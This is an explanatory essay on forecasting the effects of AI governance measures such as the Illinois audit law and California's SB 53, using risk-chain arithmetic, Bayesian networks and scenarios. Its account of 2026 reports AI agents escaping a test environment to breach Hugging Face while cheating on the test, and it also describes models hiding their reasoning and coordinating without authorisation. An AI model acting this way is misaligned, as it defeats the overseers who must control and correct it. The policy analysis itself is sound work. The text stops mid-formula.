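# Forecasting the effects of AI governance measures without a past AI crisis to learn from

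## What is being forecast, and what the record contains

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Part of this work is done by governments, through laws and regulators, and part by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), through their own policies. The measures under discussion in 2026 include audits by outside specialists, licences required before training or selling a powerful model, duties to report incidents to a public authority, and limits on which models a company may release and to whom.

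Supporters of these measures are mostly concerned with very large harms. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe engineered pathogens, financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, and autonomous weapons that set off a deadly response. They treat such a crisis as still to come, and observe that international rules have tended to follow disasters, such as nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and stricter capital requirements for banks after the 2008 crash. A government that wants to act before a crisis has to judge how much each measure would lower the probability of an unprecedented event. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and a dozen co-writers (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench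 useless rules and acting too late may leave people exposed.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI risks can't be ranked by likelihood, and that governments should instead ask which of their own capabilities would help across many different scenarios. The advice is sensible, but following it still requires forecasting. Raters score how effective each capability would be in each scenario from one to three, which is a coarser forecast of its effect. In the pilot, the research team supplied the scores itself, for 13 of the 65 capabilities.

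### The terms

An *intervention*, or measure, is a rule or practice that a government or developer adopts to reduce harm from AI. Examples include a law requiring developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and a company's own decision to hold back a model.

An *outcome* is the event whose probability the forecaster states, defined precisely enough that people can agree afterwards whether it happened. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause death or serious injury to some 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. "AI gets out of control" is too vague to be an outcome, because two honest people could disagree about whether it had happened in a given year. The outcome that matters most here is an *AI crisis*, which is large-scale harm, caused in substantial part by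 AI, that forces governments into an emergency response.

The *effect* of a measure is the probability of the outcome with the measure in place minus the probability without it. If a catastrophe has a 3% chance next year with compulsory audits and a 4% chance without them, the effect of the audits is minus one percentage point. The 4% is the *baseline risk*, the probability of the harm in a given period without the measure. A rule that halves the risk lowers a baseline of 20% by ten percentage points but a baseline of 2% by only one, so two people who agree that the rule halves the risk can still disagree tenfold about its effect if they assume different baselines.

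A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event in a new case from how often it happened in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs of its models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation. Using those runs as the reference class puts the chance of another such incident at about one in 47,000 per run. But a forecaster who knew that a particular test had a faulty connection to the internet would choose a different class and get a much higher estimate.

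The last two terms concern marking. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability they really hold. A prize for whoever put the highest number on an event that happened would be improper, since everyone would say 100%. The *Brier score* is a proper rule for yes/no events: the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, with lower scores better. A forecaster who says 70% and sees the event happen scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. It takes one line to see why honesty pays. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

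p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can do nothing about the first part, and the second part vanishes only when *q* equals *p*.

### Two questions that sound alike

The question "How likely is an AI disaster if the government adopts licensing?" has two meanings. The *conditional forecast*, written P(Y|X), where Y is the disaster and X the measure, is the probability of disaster in those futures where the government adopts licensing, for whatever reasons lead it to do so. The *interventional forecast*, written P(Y|do(X)), is the probability of disaster if somebody imposed licensing whatever the circumstances. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the interventional forecast, because licensing can go with a higher risk of disaster in one forecast and a lower risk in the other.

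An invented example shows how. It has a thousand worlds, each equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and nobody can tell which kind they are in. In dangerous worlds, governments get frightened and adopt licensing 80% of the time, while in safe worlds they adopt it 20% of the time. Licensing halves the risk of disaster in both, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous world and from 2% to 1% in a safe one.

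| | Worlds with licensing | Disasters among them | Worlds without licensing | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (500) | 400 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Safe (500) | 100 | 1 | 400 | 8 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

By construction, licensing halves the risk in every world. It looks harmful in the conditional forecasts, which are 8.2% with licensing and 5.6% without, because most of the licensed worlds are dangerous ones. Imposing licensing on all thousand worlds would result in 50 disasters in the dangerous half and 5 in the safe half, or 5.5%. Forbidding it in all of them would result in 100 and 10, or 11%. These are the interventional forecasts, and they show the true effect: licensing lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points.

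In symbols, with *z* standing for the kind of world, the two quantities differ only in their weights:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · P(z)

The conditional forecast weights each kind of world by how common it is among adopters, while the interventional forecast weights it by how common it is overall. The two agree if adoption is unrelated to danger, as when a lottery decides who gets the rule. An analyst can also recover the interventional forecast from the conditional one by comparing dangerous worlds only with each other, and safe worlds only with each other, but only if *z* covers everything that affects both the adoption of the measure and the risk of disaster. Mask mandates raise the same difficulty when officials impose them because infections are rising.

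The bias can also make a measure look more effective than it is. Suppose the adoption rates were reversed, so that cautious governments in safe worlds adopted licensing 80% of the time and reckless governments in dangerous worlds adopted it 20% of the time. The conditional forecasts would then be 2.8% with licensing and 16.4% without. Licensing would appear to cut the risk by more than four fifths, when it actually cuts it by half.

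A good scoring rule does not prevent any of this. In the original example, disaster strikes in 8.2% of licensed worlds, so a forecaster who says 8.2% for those worlds gets the best possible expected Brier score. Saying 5.5%, the figure the legislator wanted, gives a slightly worse expected score.

The push for AI rules in 2026 looked much like a response to fear. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious breach by its own agents, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the US government order the shutdown of powerful AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to toughen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll for the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres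 had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If more rules follow, they will come after conditions had already become more alarming, so a naive comparison with quieter years will make them look less effective than they are.

### The record at the end of 2026

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment OpenAI had built for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the company, no human directed the attack, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and they obtained limited private data.

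Besides Anthropic's three cases, the Associated Press timeline includes a breach of one company by a Meta model and of three companies by Google's Gemini. Australia's prime minister also said an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics in June. These cases are less independent than they appear. The same outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests in the Google and Meta cases and in earlier ones, and it traced the Meta breach to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Estimates of how often breaches occur should probably count some of these cases together.

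None of the entries on that timeline, which runs to 23 October, reports a death, an injury or a large financial loss. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned in November that some unreleased models might be too dangerous to release, and sources described tests in which models had concealed their reasoning. These people were well placed to see the danger, so their reports may deserve a lot of weight in an estimate of the baseline risk, but they did not describe a catastrophe that had already happened. Nothing in 2026 met the definition of an AI crisis, although the July breach showed, on a small scale, the gap between assumed and actual human control that Wilkinson and colleagues name as one way a crisis could start.

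The number of AI incidents depends on who is counting and what they count, so forecasters should not treat the following three figures as estimates of one quantity. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. It began as material for a report on February and March 2026. OpenAI's public page had reached 19 incidents in the autumn, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

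Timing also makes the counts harder to use. Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, but the company identified or published them months later. Cases appear to increase in September when counted by publication date, but to peak before the July breach and then decline when counted by the date they happened. That decline is weak evidence of improvement, because the most recent months always look quiet in a record that takes months to fill. A reporting law also distorts the counts, since the number of known incidents should rise when the law works.

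### Pauses and laws

According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the July breach, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. On 28 September it put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Each of these steps counts as an intervention, although a developer took it rather than a government, but what happened afterward does not by itself show what effect the step had.

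By early December, the safety company Gray Swan had published a comparison of how often different models cheat on tasks. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best, with a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The pauses may have helped, but nobody can observe what would have happened that autumn if OpenAI had kept training. The company also paused because it had reason to think its models were misbehaving, which raises the same problem as the licensing example. And the rate of cheating on a benchmark is very different from the probability of a disaster.

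Legislation has had even less time. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws, and the Illinois law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). In November California's governor recommended compulsory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In Washington the shutdown bill was still in committee in late November, and a broader bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, was being rewritten. On 2 December Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still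 described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

SB 53, the one law that has been in force for some months, is partly meant to produce evidence, as Ziosi and her colleagues explain. Companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and officials learn from the results. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the best-known AI incident of the law's first year did not meet its threshold for reporting.

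### What is missing

Researchers would need a number of AI catastrophes to measure how well governance measures prevent them, and there have been none. That record is compatible with a wide range of baseline risks. Without knowing the baseline, a researcher with good reason to believe that a rule halves the risk could still say little about how many lives it would save.

The researcher would also want comparable cases with and without the measure, which the American states seem well placed to supply. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, made that argument at the December panel Keith covered, calling the states "laboratories of democracy". His own bill came close to providing an experiment. It resembled SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, and it died in the Utah Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*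 (2026) describes. If a rule fails because of a letter from Washington rather than because local conditions are safe, adoption depends less on local danger, which is close to what an economist wants for a comparison.

Utah still doesn't work as a control for California, because the two states would have regulated the same few companies. A safety plan that a developer publishes to comply with California's law is also public in Utah, and a model that escapes from a test could cause harm in both states. Any effect SB 53 has on the risk of a catastrophe therefore applies in both. The usual catalogues of incidents don't provide a comparison either because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they sort failures by cause and harm and not by remedy. A reader can look up what went wrong, but not which safeguards were present in cases where nothing did.

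The remaining gap is time under enforcement. By early December, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and Ziosi and her co-writers were still advising on which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. A law at that stage has barely begun to have any effect. Meanwhile, the technology changes, so a result from the law's first year would describe models that developers had already replaced.

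### What people can learn from incidents, and what they can't

The incidents are still useful to a forecaster. Any claim that a measure prevents disaster assumes that somebody notices the problem and tells the right people, that those people have the authority to act, and that their action works. The events of 2026 provide direct evidence about several of these assumptions.

The record contains a fair amount of information about how systems fail. OpenAI's investigators traced the July behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that may have had no solution, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking on one another's goals. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google, Meta and Anthropic attributed their breaches to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The cause affects which measures would help. A routine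 inspection of test settings might well have caught the misconfigured environments, but it would have done less against agents that found their own way out. Unnamed industry critics quoted in the Associated Press timeline blame many of the incidents on the companies' lax security. If they are right, forecasters should expect ordinary security rules to help more than research on the models' goals. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, they should expect the benefits to be more evenly divided between the two.

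The incidents are at least as informative about institutions. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. The company's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Any forecast that assumed a leading developer would spot a breakout by its own agents within hours now needs revising.

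There is now also evidence on another link, coverage, which is whether a measure applies to the events that matter. The July breach prompted the federal shutdown bill, but the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The breach began inside a test and mainly involved a model OpenAI had never released, so it would probably fall outside the bill, much as it fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It adds that OpenAI notified the European authorities, but that the EU's rules require no independent investigation. A measure that doesn't apply to an event can't do much to prevent it, so a forecaster can use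 this evidence without knowing the probability of catastrophe.

The size of the effect is harder to forecast. The July events suggest that an order under the proposed emergency shutdown power could easily have come too late, since nobody at OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion until 20 July. To estimate how much the power would reduce catastrophic risk, a forecaster would need to know how often such a breakout would lead to mass harm, in what share of those cases someone would notice in time, and whether the system could still be shut down by then. The July agents were working with reduced safeguards in a test, and they obtained limited data and did not improve their scores. If one forecaster believed that a shutdown power would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2% and another believed 60%, nothing that happened in 2026 would show either of them to be wrong.

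## Building a scenario forecast for one policy

Two forecasters who disagree about a measure's effect can find where they disagree, even without data to settle the argument. Each lists the steps by which the measure would prevent a catastrophe and assigns a probability to every step. They may well agree on most of the steps and differ widely on one.

This section uses the example of a rule that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Illinois has passed such a rule, SB 315, so some of the details can come from a real statute.

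### The measure, its date and the outcome

"Mandatory audits" is too vague to forecast, so the forecaster has to specify who must hire an auditor, what the auditor examines, and when the requirement begins. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has met the law's requirements for that framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend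 on the result.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit provisions start a year later, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. A forecast for 2027 should therefore assume that the audits will have almost no effect that year, apart from companies' preparations for them.

The forecaster also has to describe the world without the measure. California and New York already have frontier AI laws, so the forecast should estimate what audits would add to those laws. If Congress passes an equivalent law that requires audits, the Act lets a developer comply by following the federal law instead. The Illinois audits would then add very little, so the forecast should state whether it assumes that Congress passes no such law.

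The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is a good starting point for defining the outcome. It uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, and the harm must come from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The forecaster still needs to set a time period, say 2028 and 2029, and name a person or body to decide whether a model's contribution was "material", because people will disagree about what counts.

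### The chain from rule to harm

An audit prevents a catastrophe only if four things happen. The danger has to lie with a developer the rule covers, and that developer has to go through with a genuine audit. The auditor then has to find the flaw that would have led to the harm, and the company has to fix it properly. The forecast multiplies the four:

relative risk reduction = coverage × compliance × detection × correction

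With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 for the four links, the product is 0.151, so audits would lower the risk by about 15%. From a baseline of 4%, that is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. The next table adds a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each link. Its last column shows how the estimate changes when one link moves across its range and the other three stay at their middle values.

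| Link | Low | Middle | High | Risk reduction if only this link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk covered | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11% to 19% |
| Compliance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 12% to 17% |
| Detection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4% to 26% |
| Effective correction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8% to 23% |
| All four together | 1% | 15% | 57% | |

The optimistic product is 54 times the pessimistic one. Detection accounts for a factor of seven, correction for three, coverage for 1.8 and compliance for about 1.4. Studying how much auditors find could therefore narrow the forecast more than debating whether companies will comply.

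All four numbers are shares of risk, which is easy to forget when estimating detection. Suppose a company has five flaws. Four carry 5% of the risk each, and the fifth carries 80%. An auditor who finds only the four small ones has found most of the flaws, but detection is 20% because those flaws carry 20% of the risk.

The range from 1% to 57% is also wider than it needs to be if the four uncertainties are unrelated. If each link is equally likely to take its low, middle or high value, independently of the others, there are 81 combinations, and all four links are low in only one of them. The middle four fifths of the combinations run from about 2% to 32%. That range is still wide, but a forecaster can drop the most extreme claims on both sides.

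### What the Illinois law suggests about the four numbers

Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the number of models is a poor guide to the share of the risk covered. A forecaster who mostly fears the leading companies could set coverage at 0.9. One who fears a powerful model from a company with less than $500 million in revenue would choose a lower number, because the audit duty doesn't apply to that company.

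*Compliance.* The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 with the backing of AI companies, as Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports. Companies that supported a rule will probably obey it, although they may have supported it because they expected it to cost them little. The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation (0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered) and $3 million for each later one.

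The forecast most needs evidence about detection, and a study published in November provides some. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access the auditor had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. In one task, the auditor had to spot when a developer had passed off a model's answer to a different input as the real one, and access to the model's inner layers was decisive. In another, it had to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models. Some access to the models' internals helped a great deal, but deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the auditor's training. When the task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people, more data and computing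 helped more than access did.

Detection therefore depends heavily on the terms an auditor gets. The value can't be taken from these experiments, since two of the three tasks used tiny models and none measured a share of catastrophic risk, but they are a reason to read a law's access clause closely. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the only outside investigation after the July breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. An audit on those terms belongs near the low end of the range.

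The Illinois General Assembly was more generous, giving auditors unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, though a company may restrict copying and note-taking or require them to read everything on its premises. The access clause doesn't mention querying a model or computing power for tests. The auditor's task is also narrow, limited to judging whether the company met the law's requirements and assessing its internal controls. A company could fully follow a weak framework and pass with a dangerous model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes far more demanding audits, with continuous checks that also cover misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. A value of 0.4 looks high for the Illinois audits as written.

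The audits could still cover events that the reporting rules miss. Illinois and California both require a large developer's framework to address risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that models get around oversight. Illinois also requires an independent audit of that framework, so an outsider could examine the kind of work that led to the July breach.

*Correction.* The auditor recommends improvements, but no provision requires the company to adopt them or lets the state block a release because of a finding. The company is under only indirect pressure, because it must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and the attorney general can sue it if it breaks its own framework. Managers may also fail to understand the findings, as OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early signs before the July breach.

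### When the links depend on each other

Multiplying is correct as long as each number is conditional on the earlier links having held. The number for correction, for instance, has to be the share of the flaws an auditor has found that are then corrected. The forecast goes wrong when somebody multiplies general averages for each link instead.

Suppose half of the covered risk lies with open companies, where auditors find 70% of it and the companies fix 90% of what they are told about. The other half lies with secretive companies, where the figures are 10% and 30%. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.6, the middle values in the table, but the companies where auditors find more of the risk also fix more of what is found. The share of risk both found and fixed is 63% in the open companies and 3% in the secretive ones. The average is 33%, compared with the 24% obtained by multiplying 0.4 by 0.6.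 This raises the effect of the audits from 15% to 21%.

The dependence can also be negative. Auditors might easily find deep organisational problems that a company would struggle to fix, and miss small technical faults that an engineer could fix in an afternoon. Swapping the two correction rates in the example lowers the effect to 9% without changing the averages.

A forecaster's own errors can be linked too. Somebody who overrates auditors will probably be too optimistic about both detection and correction, which makes the extreme combinations less rare. In that case, the full range of 1% to 57% describes the uncertainty better than 2% to 32%.

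### Side effects

The chain so far contains only the intended effect. A rule also changes what people do, and some of those changes add risk.

Moving offices out of Illinois would do little to help a developer avoid the law because, on Crowell & Moring's reading, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Dangerous work could still shift to companies below the revenue threshold. If this moved five percentage points of the total risk out of coverage, coverage would fall from 0.7 to 0.65 and the effect from 15% to 14%.

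Evasion matters more because it affects detection, the link with the widest range. A company that knows the date of its audit can run its riskiest experiments between visits, or teach staff what to leave out of documents. If this lowers detection from 0.4 to 0.3, the two side effects together bring the reduction down to 10.5%. The audits may also slow defensive work, for example by taking up the time of the people who fix security holes. If that adds 3% of the baseline risk, the net reduction is 7.5%, half the original figure. With the low values, audits remove only 1% of the risk, so the same added risk would make the policy slightly harmful.

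Some side effects reduce risk. For example, a company may repair a fault because it expects an auditor to find it, and a chain of events that starts with the auditor finding the fault leaves this out. If anticipation removed 5% of the risk before the audit, and the audit then removed 15% of the rest, the total reduction would be about 19%. All of these adjustments are guesses, but leaving out a side effect assumes that it is zero.

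### Larger models of the same kind

Researchers have begun to build much more detailed chains for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as how often a chain of events starts, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm it then does. For deliberate misuse, the researchers calculate how often the chain starts from the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They estimate every quantity first for attackers without AI, then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem.

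Steps that must all succeed multiply, as in the audit example. Alternative routes combine differently. Suppose an attacker can enter a network by a deceptive email, with a 30% chance of success, or through a software flaw, with a 20% chance. If the attempts are independent, at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.2) = 44%.

If the attacker must then also run malicious code undetected, with a 50% chance, the whole attack succeeds 22% of the time. A safeguard that cuts the email route's chance of success from 30% to 10% lowers the total to 14%. It stops two thirds of the email attacks that would have got through, but only about a third of successful attacks overall, because the other route stays open. Forecasters often get this step wrong when they assess a single safeguard. An attacker who gives up on email may also put more effort into software flaws, which would shrink the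 benefit further.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly draws one value from each range and calculates the result. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, which is a sensible way to handle linked errors because it keeps an optimist's estimates together. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring about gross mistakes, but the check involved only one expert, and objecting to an absurd number doesn't require knowing the right one.

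A *Bayesian network* handles dependence more directly. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the audit example, a company's openness would have arrows to both detection and correction. Once an auditor finds a flaw, the probability that the company is open rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the expected rate of correction rises from 60% to 82.5%. Multiplying the probability of detection, 0.4, by 0.825 gives the correct 33%. If the arrows are causal, the network can also give an interventional forecast. The forecaster sets "audits" to yes and deletes every arrow leading into it, so that the fear that usually prompts such a law no longer affects the answer.

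*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's contribution to hacking becomes intolerable, and works through the case of phishing. These networks are hard to build because someone has to supply so many probabilities. An item with ten yes/no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, one for each combination of causes. When modellers don't know which quantities influence which, they can use copulas, functions that describe how quantities vary together, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists among the available tools. Modellers still have to specify how strongly the quantities are linked.

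### What the modellers have not resolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants had a successful precedent from 1975, when the US nuclear regulator used chains of this kind to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. But nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, and the participants saw no comparable list for general-purpose AI.

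The participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. They were clearer that most current models treat their quantities as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so a system that can do one step may be more likely to manage the other. Modelling every link takes a lot of work, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

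More detail doesn't reliably help. Participants doubted that complicated models were worthwhile when the data are so thin, because such models can look precise while resting on weak guesses. With a chain like the one for audits, a forecaster can also make almost any policy look feeble by dividing its success into enough steps, since ten steps with a 90% chance each multiply to only 35%. Murray and colleagues warn that finely divided chains miss routes that an expert making one broader estimate would have included without thinking about it.

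Coverage is also an unresolved problem, because a risk model includes only a few of the many possible scenarios. Workshop participants therefore suspected that many current estimates are lower bounds on the total risk. The estimated percentage by which a measure reduces that risk could still be too high. If the missing scenarios are ones that no auditor could affect, such as an attack with a stolen AI model, adding them raises the total risk and lowers the percentage that audits remove.

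The hardest problem is checking the forecasts. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no AI catastrophes to compare these forecasting models with. Workshop participants suggested testing how much the result changes when an input changes, and running trials on single parts of a chain. Trials look especially promising for audits, because researchers can plant a flaw in an AI model and see who finds it. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which a team with access to the model's internal parameters and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not. A few dozen such exercises, with different kinds of flaws, would narrow the estimated range for an audit's chance of detecting a flaw more than refining the arithmetic would.

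The participants also saw value in running several imperfect models side by side, since these may give the same ranking of two measures even when their damage estimates are far apart. A shared ranking is useful if the models were built separately, but it adds nothing if they all use the same guess about auditors.

### Testing the forecast against a story

The four numbers in the audit forecast are averages over very different futures, and an average can hide a future in which the policy does nothing. To check for this, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks advocates to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. If advocates can't write such a story, that counts heavily against the proposal, but writing one doesn't prove that the policy is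 good.

The group's example is liability, meaning laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The scenario is set in 2027, when an invented American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain must either carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4 or stop and lose the race. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier in the story, but it doesn't remove this dilemma.

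Audits would not help much more. Under the Illinois timetable, they would begin a year too late. Had they begun earlier, an auditor might have told OpenBrain that Agent-4 was dangerous, but OpenBrain already suspected this, and the finding would not have slowed the competitor. The weakest step in this scenario is correcting a problem once it is found, so better access for auditors, which seemed the obvious improvement based on the averages, would make little difference.

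A defender of liability can reply that the story is implausible. If the main danger is people misusing AI, courts and governments will still be there afterwards to make the developer pay, so the threat of having to pay can work as a deterrent. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and thinks it helps that the two sides are now arguing about which future is likelier. It also accepts that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem. It asks the policy's defender to find a story in which the policy matters, and to say how probable that story is and how much they had to contrive events to reach it.

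A forecaster can represent this disagreement by assigning weights to the scenarios. The values in the next table are invented, with compliance set at 0.9 wherever the rule applies.

| Scenario | Share of risk | Detection | Correction | Reduction within the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a covered company's model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.5% |
| Race with an uncontrolled internal system | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4% |
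| Developer outside the rule | 0.3 | – | – | 0% |

Overall, audits reduce the risk by 14%, close to the original estimate. Someone who thinks the race is much more likely might assign it 0.6 of the risk and misuse only 0.1. Using the same values for audits in every scenario, that person would estimate a 6% reduction. The two forecasters may disagree only about how likely each scenario is.

One scenario is not enough for this purpose, partly because a detailed story feels more probable than it is. The AI Futures Project calls focusing on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a wider set in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It chose nine yes/no questions about the future, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it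 judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

A set of scenarios like this shows where a policy fails, but the share of scenarios in which the policy works is not a probability. The Centre for Future Generations describes its scenarios as "not predictive". It left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, even though it said they were not unlikely, because futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers. So if audits helped in six of its ten scenario types, that would not mean they had a 60% chance of helping.

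### What tabletop exercises add

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and other actors, and respond to each other as a crisis unfolds. The AI Futures Project runs one and values it because each player pursues their own role's interests. This makes a company less likely to do whatever suits the story, which can easily happen when a single author writes every part.

This can reveal missing links in the audit forecast with little effort. The player running a developer might schedule the audit just before a new model finishes training, so that the auditor examines a system the company is about to replace. Another might hire away the only auditors who understand the technology. Neither move appears in the four-link chain, and either could make detection much less likely. A forecaster who sees such a move learns that it is possible and how it would work.

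How often a move occurs in the games is not a reliable estimate of its real probability. If developers dodged the audit in three games out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the games were random samples of the real future. They aren't, because the organisers pick the opening situation and decide what the players know, and the players don't risk their own money or jobs. Real leaders also act on pride or confusion, which a player who carefully follows a role's incentives may leave out. Running a thousand games would give a precise estimate only of how people behave in that game, so the forecaster would still need other evidence to estimate the probability of the move.

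## Estimating the baseline risk from few or no events

The audit forecast was a relative reduction in risk of about 15%, and its value depends on the baseline. For a catastrophe that just reaches the $1 billion threshold in the Illinois law, audits save an average of $30 million a year if the baseline is 20% a year, but only $150,000 if it is 0.1%, which might not cover the cost of a single audit. The forecaster has to estimate the baseline from a record that contains no catastrophes.

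### What an empty record excludes

Suppose the annual risk of an AI crisis is a fixed number *p*, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians exclude any value of *p* that would have given the observed run a chance below 5%. The highest value that remains, the 95% upper bound, is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

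p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

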